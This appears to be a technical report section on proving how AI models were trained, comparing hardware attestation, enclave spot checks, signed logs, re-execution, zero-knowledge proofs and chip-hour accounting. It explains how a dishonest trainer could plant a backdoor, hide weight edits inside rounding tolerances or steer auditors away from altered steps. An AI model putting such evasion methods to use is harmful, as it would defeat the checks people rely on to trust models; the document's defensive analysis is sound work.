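Training takes much more memory than storing the finished model. The Open-1B run, by Donaghy and colleagues, used two bytes to store each weight and another eight per weight for the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. At ten bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 10 terabytes, which would fill 125 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Training software therefore splits the weights into shards and gives one to each GPU.

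When a model is split across machines, no machine can hash the finished file alone. Each machine can hash its own shard, but the model that people download is usually assembled from the shards afterwards. If unmeasured software assembles it, the record no longer links the training to the published file.

The machines also exchange data at every step. Each GPU uses its own examples to compute a gradient, the direction in which the weights should move, and the machines add the gradients together over a network. Someone who alters one gradient in transit changes the weights on every machine, even if every machine measured its code and data correctly. The machines therefore have to encrypt and authenticate this traffic.

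For a verifier to replay a step exactly, the machines must also add the gradients in a fixed order, because rounding depends on the order. Donaghy and colleagues did this on six servers with eight GPUs each. Adding one large block of gradients across the servers took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for Nvidia's standard software. Hashing the complete training state took another 6 seconds per step, when a typical step took 28 seconds. They expect to remove nearly all of that time by hashing on the GPUs.

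Long runs also stop and restart. Engineering problems split Open-1B's 29.5-day run into seven segments. Each new segment began from a saved checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the team confirmed that these gave the same hashes as before.

A reboot clears the PCRs, so each segment needs its own quote, and the hash of its starting state must match the hash of the state the previous segment saved. That state includes the weights, and *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also lists the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the dataset. If the record covered only the weights, the owner could skip part of the data between segments without changing any recorded hash.

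### Joining the attestations

Suppose a run uses 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, each with eight GPUs and four switch chips. The verifier receives 128 TPM quotes and 1,536 device reports. A program can check that many signatures quickly, but establishing that all the machines worked on the same job is harder. The 128 valid quotes could come from 128 separate runs, and a server with no attestation could have contributed gradients to any of them.

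A workable design for joining the quotes would probably look like this:

1. A coordinator writes a description of the run, with hashes of the code, settings, base model and data, and a list of the machines' attestation keys. Every machine extends the hash of this description into a PCR.
2. Each machine creates a key for network traffic and puts its hash in a quote. The other machines check the quote and accept connections only from machines on the list.
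3. If a machine fails, the coordinator issues a new list, and every machine extends its hash too.
4. At each checkpoint, every machine measures the shard it saves.
5. A measured program assembles the final shards, checks them against the recorded hashes and hashes the finished file.

This design still depends on every machine being secure, because each machine's gradients affect the whole model. If each of 128 servers independently had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 1 − 0.999^128, or about 12%.

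### AFTUNE's grid of blocks

AFTUNE leaves the training machines unprotected. Jin, Zhang and colleagues designed it, in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), for a client who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model. The client supplies the data and settings but never sees the weights. The provider might skip work, start from a cheaper model or plant a backdoor. It controls everything except an enclave on an ordinary processor, and Jin and colleagues assume that the enclave is secure.

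The provider trains on normal GPUs while AFTUNE divides the run into a grid of blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers of the network over a few consecutive steps, for example four layers for eight steps. AFTUNE saves only the values at a block's edges:

- the activations, which are the numbers one layer passes to the next
- the gradients that travel back through the layers in the other direction
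- the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of the block's steps.

These values are enough to compute everything inside the block. The provider hashes them during the run and sends the hashes to the client. To save time, the GPU splits each large array into chunks and hashes them in parallel, and the main processor then hashes the list of results.

After the run, the client chooses a block to check. The provider loads the saved values into the enclave, where an attested program confirms that they match the hashes sent earlier. The program then recomputes the block and compares its results with the saved ones, allowing for small rounding differences. It tells the client only whether the block passed. (The paper's pseudocode hashes the recomputed values instead, which would reject an honest block after the slightest rounding difference, so an implementer should follow the written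 description.)

The provider computes the hashes itself, so they prove little on their own. They are useful because neighbouring blocks share edges. The activations leaving one block are the activations entering the next, so the provider can't give the two blocks different versions. The chain of blocks ends at the client's own data and at the hash of the base model, which the provider must publish before it agrees to any fine-tuning job.

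*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also uses a processor enclave to check an untrusted GPU's work, for training that adds noise to protect people's privacy. Its enclave keeps the model and optimiser state and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work. AFTUNE's enclave needs to hold only one block at a time, so it suits larger models better. The test machine's enclave had 16 gigabytes of memory.

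### What the recording costs

Jin and colleagues measured the extra training time, the storage for 2,048 training examples, and the time the enclave took to check one block.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
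| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 × 4 | 32% | 315 GB | 25 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 × 8 | 19% | 214 GB | 58 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 × 16 | 14% | 165 GB | 84 s |

For comparison, AFTUNE reports training ViT-Large, a much smaller image classifier, entirely inside the enclave. This took 211 seconds instead of 6.8, an overhead of about 3,000%. AFTUNE's recording added 26% to 71% for the same model. The enclave ran on the main processor, so much of the 3,000% probably comes from not using a GPU. That figure is a poor guide to the overhead of a GPU in protected mode, such as the one PAL\*M uses.

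The figures in the table are for SGD, a simple optimiser. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, Llama's overhead rises from 21% to 33% and its storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes.

The figures are also for a provider that saves the weights only occasionally and reconstructs the states in between when a client asks for them. Each reconstructed state has to match the recorded hash exactly, so the provider's GPUs must give repeatable results. Jin and colleagues nevertheless present AFTUNE as working without deterministic hardware. Saving the weights after every group of eight steps avoids this requirement, but it takes 356 gigabytes for Llama and raises the overhead to 32%.

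The provider can delete the saved values once the client finishes checking. It can also save only the hashes and repeat the whole run when the client asks for a block, which doubles the computation needed for training.

### The odds of catching a change

Checking every block would take far longer than the training. With batches of 16 examples, the middle Llama configuration in the table has 128 steps and 32 layers, divided into 16 × 8 = 128 blocks. At 48 seconds per block, one enclave would need about 1 hour 40 minutes to check a run that lasted 76 seconds. Clients can use several enclaves at once, but most would check only a sample of the blocks.

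If a run has N blocks, the provider has altered k of them, and the client checks m at random, the chance of missing every altered block is

P(miss) = C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose N is 1,000 and m is 10. If the provider altered 100 blocks, the chance of a miss is (900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991), or about 35%, so the client catches the provider about 65% of the time. With 29 checks, the figure rises to 95%.

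If the provider altered only one block, ten checks would have a 1% chance of catching it, and the client would need 950 checks for a 95% chance.

A serious attack may alter very few blocks. Xia and colleagues point out that after one bad step, every later step can be a correct calculation from the altered weights. Checking a small sample of blocks will probably expose a provider who skips half the training, since that requires inventing results for many blocks. The same check may miss a single edit to the weights because it leaves only one or a few bad blocks.

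Jin and colleagues argue that the provider has to cheat without knowing which blocks the client will check, and that repeated audits raise the chance of detection towards certainty. This is a good argument about a provider who cheats many customers to save money, but it is much weaker for someone who wants to plant one backdoor in one model and needs to escape detection only once.

### Choosing which blocks to check

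Jin and colleagues also reply that clients don't have to choose blocks to verify at random. To look for backdoors and poisoned data, they say, a client "need only verify the input block at each training step". The input block contains the first layers, where the training text enters the network. They suggest checking one block per step to detect a substituted model, and a few random blocks to detect skipped training.

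In the Llama configuration, one block in eight is an input block, so a run with 1,000 blocks has 125 of them. Checking them all takes about 100 minutes of enclave time, compared with eight minutes for ten random blocks. The full check would let the client reliably detect if the provider had replaced the input text.

But the client would miss other ways of planting a backdoor. The target answers enter the calculation at the last layers, so a provider could change them and leave the input text alone. The input block would then correctly process misleading gradients from the layers above it. A provider could also edit the weights of a middle layer directly. ROME, the method used for PoisonGPT, changes the weights of a single layer.

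Also checking the last block at each step would catch changed answers and bring the total to 250 blocks. An edit to a middle layer would still go undetected unless the client happened to check its block. An attacker can read the same published advice as the client and avoid the blocks it recommends, although Jin and colleagues say that attackers can't know a client's strategy.

A provider can hash invented numbers, and only the checks can expose this. The paper is therefore wrong to claim that the existence of the hashes proves that training took place.

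Xia and colleagues tested whether choosing more carefully which steps to check saves time. Their system replays parts of a fine-tuning run on a GPU, without an enclave, and mostly checks steps where the provider reported unusual changes in the error or the weights. They set the number of checks to give at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step in a 100-step run.

| Alteration | Random checks | Directed checks | Change in audit time |
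|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four, 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate multiplied by four, 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped, 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The skipped updates did not look unusual, so most of the directed checks went to the wrong steps. Xia and colleagues also needed to know which steps they had altered before they could work out how many checks were enough, and a real client would not know which steps were altered. A dishonest provider could also report smoother values to draw checks away from the steps it changed.

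### Hiding a change in the rounding error

AFTUNE compares results from a GPU with results from an ordinary processor, and the two round differently. Its checking program therefore accepts a block if

‖recomputed − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖ ≤ τ

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and τ is the tolerance. If the recorded values are (3, 4), their length is 5. Recomputed values of (3, 4.01) differ from these by 0.01, which gives a relative error of 0.002. With τ = 0.01, the provider could move the result by up to 0.05 without failing the check.

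The tolerance has to be larger than the rounding errors in honest training and smaller than any harmful change. Whether such a value exists depends partly on how many digits the computer keeps. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, keeps between two and three significant digits, while float32 keeps about seven.

Jin and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In the first, they changed the activations of a model already in use until it gave a different answer. At bfloat16, many of the changes needed were about as small as ordinary rounding errors, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. At float32, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack could be distinguished from them. They conclude that checks on a model's answers need at least float32.

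In the second test, they changed a model's weights to add a backdoor or make the model answer one example wrongly. These changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in recomputed training, even at bfloat16. This is encouraging for training records, but the test measured the smallest single change that worked. A provider could instead spread tiny changes in the same direction across hundreds of blocks, keeping each within the tolerance. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for this reason, citing earlier work on how small shifts can accumulate.

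*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases the tolerance on how much gradients differed when honest training was replayed on ten types of GPU. Its checker compares the whole distribution of differences with these measurements, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few numbers. None of the test attacks succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance, and the system added 14.3% to the computation. OVIG detects only changes that show up in the gradients, and the people who replay the training need access to the data.

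The alternative is to require an exact match. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps from models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got the same bits every time, using the same type of GPU and software. The deterministic settings and recording together made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

*Hawkeye* reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia GPU generations exactly on an ordinary processor, so it may eventually give AFTUNE exact matches too. A training step also includes other operations, and an enclave would need to reproduce all of them.

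### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses, published in September 2026, for researchers who want to prove to the public what data they trained on. It makes its spot checks during the run, on the trainer's own GPUs. For each update, the software does the following:

1. It records a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state and a hash of the batch of data.
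2. It runs the update and records the new summary and hash.
3. It derives a random number from the record so far. In about 1% of updates, this number triggers a replay.
4. In a replay, it restores the earlier state and runs the declared update again. It compares the summary, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
5. It signs the record, adds it to a hash chain and moves to a new signing key.

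The trainer must commit to a result before learning whether the software will replay it. A verifier can later check the chain on one processor core, using a small, constant amount of memory, and can search it for hashes of particular passages.

The summary is small enough to record at every update. For a row of weights θ, the software computes θQ, where Q is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than the row has weights. Suppose the row is (2, 5, 1) and the summary is its total, 8. Changing one weight changes the total, so someone hiding a change has to alter at least two weights, for example to make the row (3, 4, 1). If Q has l columns, they have to alter at least l + 1 weights in the row to keep the summary the same.

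Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced training data in a 100-million-weight model. The system detected the changes almost every time at the rates used in published poisoning attacks. However, they spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of detecting at least one of 500 altered updates is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A trainer who put all the bad data into one large batch would have only about a 1% chance of being caught.

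They also tried to train a model to behave differently while keeping the summary the same, and the summary revealed every attempt shown in their plots. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, because a replay compares only one weight directly. Suppose Q has 100 columns and someone hides a change to 101 of a model's 2.02 billion weights. The guaranteed chance of catching it in that update is 0.01 × 101 / 2.02 billion, or about one in two billion.

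Training a model with 2.02 billion weights split between two H100 GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma describe this run as both FSDP, which splits the stored weights, and tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within a layer, so it is unclear which method the result applies to. They also tested a 1.03-billion-weight model with a full copy on each GPU.

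### Trust without special hardware

Training Witnesses uses no TPM or TEE, even though Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer is malicious and controls the training script, data, memory and storage. Their proofs rely on a zkVM, software that produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. The version they tested instead hides its signing keys on the trainer's computer, inside a program whose code is deliberately hard to understand. They assume that the trainer can't extract the code, imitate the program or modify it without invalidating the record.

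That is a strong assumption about someone who has the program and unlimited time. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed. But they did not commission a professional security audit, and they do not claim that the program is fully secure. Someone who extracted the program's main signing key could forge a record for any run.

A TEE could strengthen this part by holding the signing key and choosing which updates to replay, and a remote verifier could confirm which program was doing so. The replays would still run on the trainer's GPU, so either that GPU would need its own protection or the TEE would have to repeat the calculation itself, as AFTUNE's enclave does.

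### How far this is from frontier scale

The largest model in the AFTUNE tests had 14 billion weights, and its recorded runs lasted two and a half minutes at most. Training Witnesses has been demonstrated on two GPUs. By comparison, the main Olmo 3 run used 1,024 GPUs for about 56 days, and the most expensive commercial runs cost roughly a hundred times as much.

Some overheads should stay in proportion as runs grow. For example, replaying 1% of updates adds about the same share of computation to a long run as to a short one. Storage could be a bigger problem for AFTUNE, which produces 146 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, a run on about 98 million text sequences, as many as Open-1B used, would produce about 7 million gigabytes, although the provider could delete most of it during the run.

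Restarts are a problem for Training Witnesses because its proof assumes that the verifier rejects any run that stops early. Otherwise, a trainer could cheat, abandon the run whenever a replay was about to expose the cheating, and try again. Open-1B would have failed under this rule. A long run would need a way to resume from a recorded checkpoint without letting the trainer avoid a replay.

The size of each step may be the hardest limit. To audit Open-1B, one GPU repeats the work of all 48 in sequence, so a 28-second step would take about 22 minutes at the original speed. With 10,000 GPUs and steps of the same length, replaying one step on one GPU would take more than three days. AFTUNE divides a step by layer, but each block still has to process every example in the batch. A large run could also record a hash of each machine's gradient before the gradients are added together. A verifier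 could then check one machine's share of a step and check the addition separately, though this is untested in both systems.

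## What does hardware add to signed logs and mathematical proofs?

A developer doesn't need special hardware to support a claim about training. An ordinary server can sign the record, a public log can preserve it, another party can repeat the work, or a mathematical proof can make repeating it unnecessary. A verifier can compare these methods with a TPM or a TEE by asking who could still lie and how much work checking takes.

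### Signed pipelines

Software companies already sign records of how they build programs, and several projects now use the same tools for models. In the in-toto framework, whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the hashes of its input and output files. A separate policy sets out who may perform each step and in what order, so a verifier can notice a missing step or an unexpected signer. With Sigstore, a service for making and checking signatures, developers don't have to guard a signing key for years. A signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public log.

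For a fine-tuning run, the signed statement is roughly

Sign(h(M'), h(M), h(D), h(T))

where M' is the finished model, M the base model, D the dataset and T the configuration. An AICert record contains much the same hashes, but its TPM quote also covers the software that computed them. An in-toto signature shows only who made the statement, and a dishonest signer can put any hashes in it.

*AIBoMGen* deals with dishonest developers by having the training platform run each job in a container and sign the in-toto statement itself. Users can't run their own code, because it could falsify the record. The prototype therefore supports only a few kinds of TensorFlow job, such as classifying images.

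The verifier still has to trust the platform's operator, who could sign a record of a run that never happened. The prototype also signs every job with the same key, so anyone who stole the key could forge a record for any job. The paper suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, which would give outsiders a reason to trust it that they wouldn't have if a company ran the platform for its own models.

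Making a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average for training jobs lasting 13 to 231 seconds, or about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. The timing tests lengthened jobs by adding passes over the data, so they don't show how recording time grows with file size. The paper reports that the platform reliably detects changes to recorded files, as expected from hashes and signatures. Its security evaluation lists threats and countermeasures but gives no success rates for attacks. It acknowledges that a user who broke out of the container could corrupt a run, and that the platform would not detect poisoned data in a valid format.

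*AIBoMGen* objects to TEEs because they add expense, tie developers to particular hardware and have a history of security flaws. The first two objections are reasonable. The security objection is weaker, because an administrator of an ordinary server can alter a job without breaking a TEE. The paper proposes adding TEEs later, partly so that users could run their own scripts.

Signed records are useful only if somebody rejects models that lack them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each model before an organisation trains with it or deploys it. The developer states which data, code, software versions, settings and hardware the run used, and signs these claims through Sigstore. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a file format that can run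 hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing.

Tan and colleagues present a design and a plan for testing it, but no results. Their gate can confirm that a claim belongs to an exact file and that a particular party signed it, but not that the claim is true. They also acknowledge that the gate can't reliably detect subtle backdoors.

The same problem affects *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), which describes a chain of signatures from the training data to each answer a model gives. The sample record includes a field declaring that all the data is licensed, but the signature on that field shows only who made the declaration. The document is an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not an IETF standard. Its March 2026 version carried an expiry date of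 October 2, 2026.

### Public logs

A TPM signs each quote separately and publishes no list of them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models and calls both "version 3". The developer could show a regulator the record of the model trained on licensed novels and customers the record of the other, and both records would be genuine. They could also delete a record that had become embarrassing.

A transparency log is a public list of records that lets people detect any later change or deletion. It usually arranges the records in a Merkle tree. In simplified form, the root for four records a, b, c and d is

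R4 = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

The log's operator signs and publishes this root. To show that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a || b), and the verifier recomputes R4. Such a proof needs about 20 hashes for a log with a million records.

The tree also shows whether the operator has kept the old records. When the log held only a and b, its root was R2 = H(a || b). R4 is computed from R2 and H(c || d), so if the operator supplies H(c || d), anyone with R2 can confirm that the new log extends the old one. If the operator had deleted a, it could not make the calculation produce R4 without breaking the hash function.

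An operator could still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. The regulator and customers would discover this if they compared the roots they had received. A transparency log therefore needs independent observers who save roots and exchange them.

A log can also help an honest developer whose attestation key has been stolen. If verifiers accept only logged records, the thief has to publish any forged record in the log, where the developer can find it. The log doesn't help when the developer forges the records, and it contains nothing about runs that nobody submitted.

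*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines a log with hardware attestation. The system, from Intel Labs, runs each stage of a model's development inside a TEE (Intel TDX in the prototype) and sends a signed record to a modified version of Sigstore's log. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages. The TEE provides evidence of which software made a record, and the log makes it hard to hide the record later.

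Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, a well-known text model, and versions of a search-ranking program based on language models with roughly 2 billion weights. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from generating the records. They call these tests preliminary and don't report individual running times.

Atlas protects data on the way to the GPU but leaves attesting what happens on the GPU, and training across several machines, to future work. PAL\*M has since added an attested GPU to a similar design, though without a public log.

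Atlas also excludes physical attacks and assumes that the log's operator is honest. The second assumption removes part of the benefit of a transparency log, which is designed to let outsiders check the operator. In the prototype, the checking program runs alongside the training job, so a sceptical verifier would need to run it on a separate machine.

### Repeating the training

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on signatures can have someone repeat the training run. In an "optimistic" scheme, the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it, so most runs need no repetition. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* made such a scheme work across different types of GPU in 2024.

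The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits or fewer after each layer of the network. Rounding removes most of the differences between GPUs, but values close to a midpoint can still round differently. If the computers round to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on the trainer's GPU becomes 2, while 2.5001 on the auditor's becomes 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

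The trainer logs a rounding direction only for values far enough from a whole number, and logs "ignore" for the rest. Copying every direction would cause new errors. For example, if the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, an auditor who gets 3.0001 and copies that direction will round up to 4.

With this method, auditors reproduced the exact weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. The largest model was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 used about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 43 gigabytes for one pass over the text, although the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step.

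If the auditor gets a different model, the two sides look for the point where they diverged. Both have put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, so each comparison halves the search, and 1,024 checkpoints take only ten comparisons. A judge then repeats only the short stretch of training between the last matching checkpoint and the first that differs. Settling a dispute this way takes little computation, but the auditor first has to repeat the training.

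The scheme needs at least one honest auditor, who must see the data and the weights. It also leaves the trainer a little freedom, because a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use can try different rounding directions near the midpoints and publish the model it likes best. The paper argues that the trainer can't use this to plant a backdoor of its choice, but leaves a full analysis for later.

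Later work eliminated the need for a rounding log. In *Verde* (2025), several trainers run the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement. Verde uses RepOps, the software library that later let different makes of chip replay Open-1B's training exactly. Verde works only if at least one trainer is honest, which is less likely if they all rent from the same data centre or have a reason to collude.

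Donaghy and colleagues found that optimised standard software ran 6.8 times as fast as RepOps on one server and about five times as fast on the full six-server cluster. The gap narrowed mainly because the slow network between servers slowed the standard software more, so the gap would probably be wider on a faster network.

Donaghy and colleagues expect many volunteers to check Open-1B one step at a time. Checking every step would take at least as much computation as the original run. If volunteers chose steps at random, 81,000 replays would leave about 37% of the 81,000 steps unchecked, so somebody would have to coordinate them. They describe RepOps as proprietary, so volunteers would have to trust it or find a way to examine it.

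Checking a sample takes less work but still requires substantial computation. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, which took 363 seconds. The provider had to commit to its records before the verifier drew ten steps at random. The verifier then replayed 34 steps and found a false report in about 145 seconds, 40% of the training time, even though it stopped at the first problem. AFTUNE's sampled replay needs a TEE to hide the weights from the client.

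### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret inputs. The verifier usually doesn't have to repeat the calculation. The prover first commits to the secret numbers, much as a hash commits someone to a file. Software then expresses the calculation as equations, and the prover answers random challenges about them.

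The sumcheck protocol, a common part of these systems, shows why random challenges work. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the two cases for y and sends the result, p(x) = 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which p(5) = 37. The prover sends g(5, y) as q(y) = 11 + 15y, and the verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
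3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and checks that q(4) and g(5, 4) are both 71.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as p(x) = 2 + 8x. This matches the true formula only at x = 0, so after a random choice of x, the prover almost always has another false claim to prove. Real systems choose x from around 2^255 values. Each round removes one variable, so a sum with a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Neural networks consist largely of such sums. Because the weights are secret, the verifier does the last check against the prover's commitments.

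Proving a whole training run means proving every step, including how the program adjusted the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes per step for a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with only 10 million weights. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about ten days. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* puts Kaizen's time at 22 minutes per step and reports that its own method took six seconds to train and audit a comparable step.

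*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much faster system for proving that a language model came from a public starting point, a declared training program and a committed dataset. It reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA fine-tuning, or five to nine hours for 1,000 steps, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. If these figures are right, small fine-tuning jobs could have something very close to a training record without trusted hardware. The figures should be treated with caution, though, because a year later Liang and colleagues still considered it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, and they left this system out of their comparison.

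Liang and colleagues avoid the training steps altogether and prove a property of the finished weights:

v = L(f(θ, S))

Here θ is the weights, S is a set of test texts, f runs the model on them, and L turns the output into a score, such as how badly the model predicts the next word. The procedure is:

1. The auditor chooses the scoring rule and an acceptable range.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
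3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and sends the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the range.

The trainer can't tune the model to the test, because they have to commit to the model first. This would help a safety institute that wanted to test a secret model on new questions.

However, the proof contains no information about how the model was trained, even though Liang and colleagues call it a "proof of training". A model trained on pirated books can get a valid proof, and so can an edited model like PoisonGPT. They warn against treating the proof as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

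For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the reported times are 41 to 59 seconds to make a proof and less than half a second to check it. The trainer also spends 138 to 206 seconds committing to the weights, once per model. At 13 billion weights, the proof takes 131 seconds, and the reported figures imply about half an hour for the commitment. These times are estimates rather than timings of complete proofs for real models, because they are totals of separate measurements, some of them interpolated, on made-up numbers.

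The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and the verifier needs to know that this copy matches the model people use. Measured software in a TEE could establish this link by reading the original file, making the rounded copy, and signing the file's hash together with the commitment.

### Choosing a method

When the training data is public, exact re-execution gives the strongest evidence, because anyone can check the result without trusting a chipmaker. However, the builder must have planned for re-execution, and someone must be willing to pay for the checks. When the data is secret, hardware attestation is currently the most practical way to link a model with billions of weights to its training data without relying on the platform's operator or showing the data to an auditor. A transparency log adds little overhead and makes records harder to hide or replace later.

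The hardware figures in the table come from PAL\*M's fine-tuning tests and leave out the slowdown from the TEE itself. The log figures come from Atlas and include the slowdown from its TEE. The methods ran on different models and machines, so small differences in overhead mean little.

| Method | Who could still lie | Overhead | Largest model shown | Can the training data stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
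| Signed pipeline | The platform's operator or someone with its key | About 0.4 seconds per small job | Small TensorFlow models | Yes, except from the platform |
| Transparency log | Whoever submits the record; also the log's operator if nobody compares roots | Under 8% | About 2 billion weights | Yes, the log needs only hashes |
| Re-execution | The trainer, if no honest auditor repeats the altered steps | 13–50% on matching GPUs, about five times the training time across chip types, plus the repeated work | 14 billion weights | No, the auditor needs it |
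| Zero-knowledge proof of training steps | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | About 15 minutes per step in 2024; 17–31 seconds reported for LoRA in 2025 | 10 million weights in 2024 | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Nobody about the score, but the trainer can still lie about the training | 131 seconds per proof, plus about half an hour once per model | 13 billion weights, estimated | Yes |
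| Hardware attestation | Chipmakers, authors of the measured software and people with physical access | 0.1–2.3% | 8 billion weights | Yes |

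## Can records show that no other training took place?

A valid training record gives a verifier no information about runs that nobody recorded. A developer could fine-tune a model on licensed novels, publish a perfect record of that run, and train another model on pirated novels in the same data centre the next day. To show that this didn't happen, the developer would have to account for nearly all its computing time, and the verifier would have to know how many chips the developer had.

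### Why regulators need negative claims

A record of one model may be enough to check a rule that the model must pass a test before release. A limit on how much training anybody does is harder to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement in which a coalition of countries, led by the United States and China, would limit the size of training runs. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. An inspector would need evidence that no run above the limit took place anywhere.

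Hidden runs can also undermine rules about single models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a loophole in laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation. A developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. The record of the smaller run could be entirely accurate and would contain the hash of the teacher's answers, but it would not show how much computation the teacher had needed.

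Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide an inspector's job into four tasks:

- confirm that declared training and use happened as described
- confirm that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules
- rule out undeclared work in known data centres
- rule out hidden data centres.

Training records help most with checking declared work. A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspector does worst, so even excellent records achieve little if nobody has looked for hidden chips.

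### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the computing time a developer had with the time its records account for. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and an inspector examines a 30-day month. The chips provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records account for 95% of them, 360,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for.

To turn this remainder into a limit on hidden training, the inspector needs the chips' maximum speed and the share of it that training could use:

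C ≤ U × 3,600 × P × e

C is the number of hidden operations, U is the number of unexplained chip-hours, P is the peak operations per second, and e is the highest plausible utilisation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit formats common in training, and about twice as many in 8-bit formats.

| Assumption about the unexplained hours | Most hidden training in one month |
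|---|---|
| 16-bit training at 40% of peak | 5.2 × 10^23 operations |
| 16-bit training at 100% of peak | 1.3 × 10^24 operations |
| 8-bit training at 100% of peak | 2.6 × 10^24 operations |

The lowest figure is close to the 5.8 × 10^23 operations that Ansari gives for training BLOOM, a 2022 large language model. All three are below 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But a developer could save a checkpoint each month and resume the hidden run from it the next. If the gap were the same every month, the run would pass 10^25 in the fourth month under the most cautious assumption and in the twentieth under the least cautious. The inspector therefore has to add up the gaps over the longest period a hidden run could last.

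The records may also account for fewer chip-hours than the inspector estimates. If a record gives only the number of operations, the inspector has to estimate how long they took. Suppose the inspector assumes 40% utilisation but the developer secretly achieves 50%. Work that the inspector estimates at 6.84 million chip-hours then takes only 5.47 million, and the real gap is 1.73 million chip-hours instead of 360,000.

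Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation, but this can make an honest developer look guilty. If the inspector assumes 50% and the developer manages only 40%, the records will again leave 1.73 million chip-hours unexplained, although nothing is hidden. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters achieve in practice, and helping inefficient developers reach that level.

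### Workload certificates

A hardware-backed record could reduce this uncertainty by showing which chips a job used and for how long. Baker and colleagues call such records workload certificates and want chips to produce one for every job. The developer declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where the weights and data will be in memory. The chip's system software checks the declaration against the code and data, then signs the certificate.

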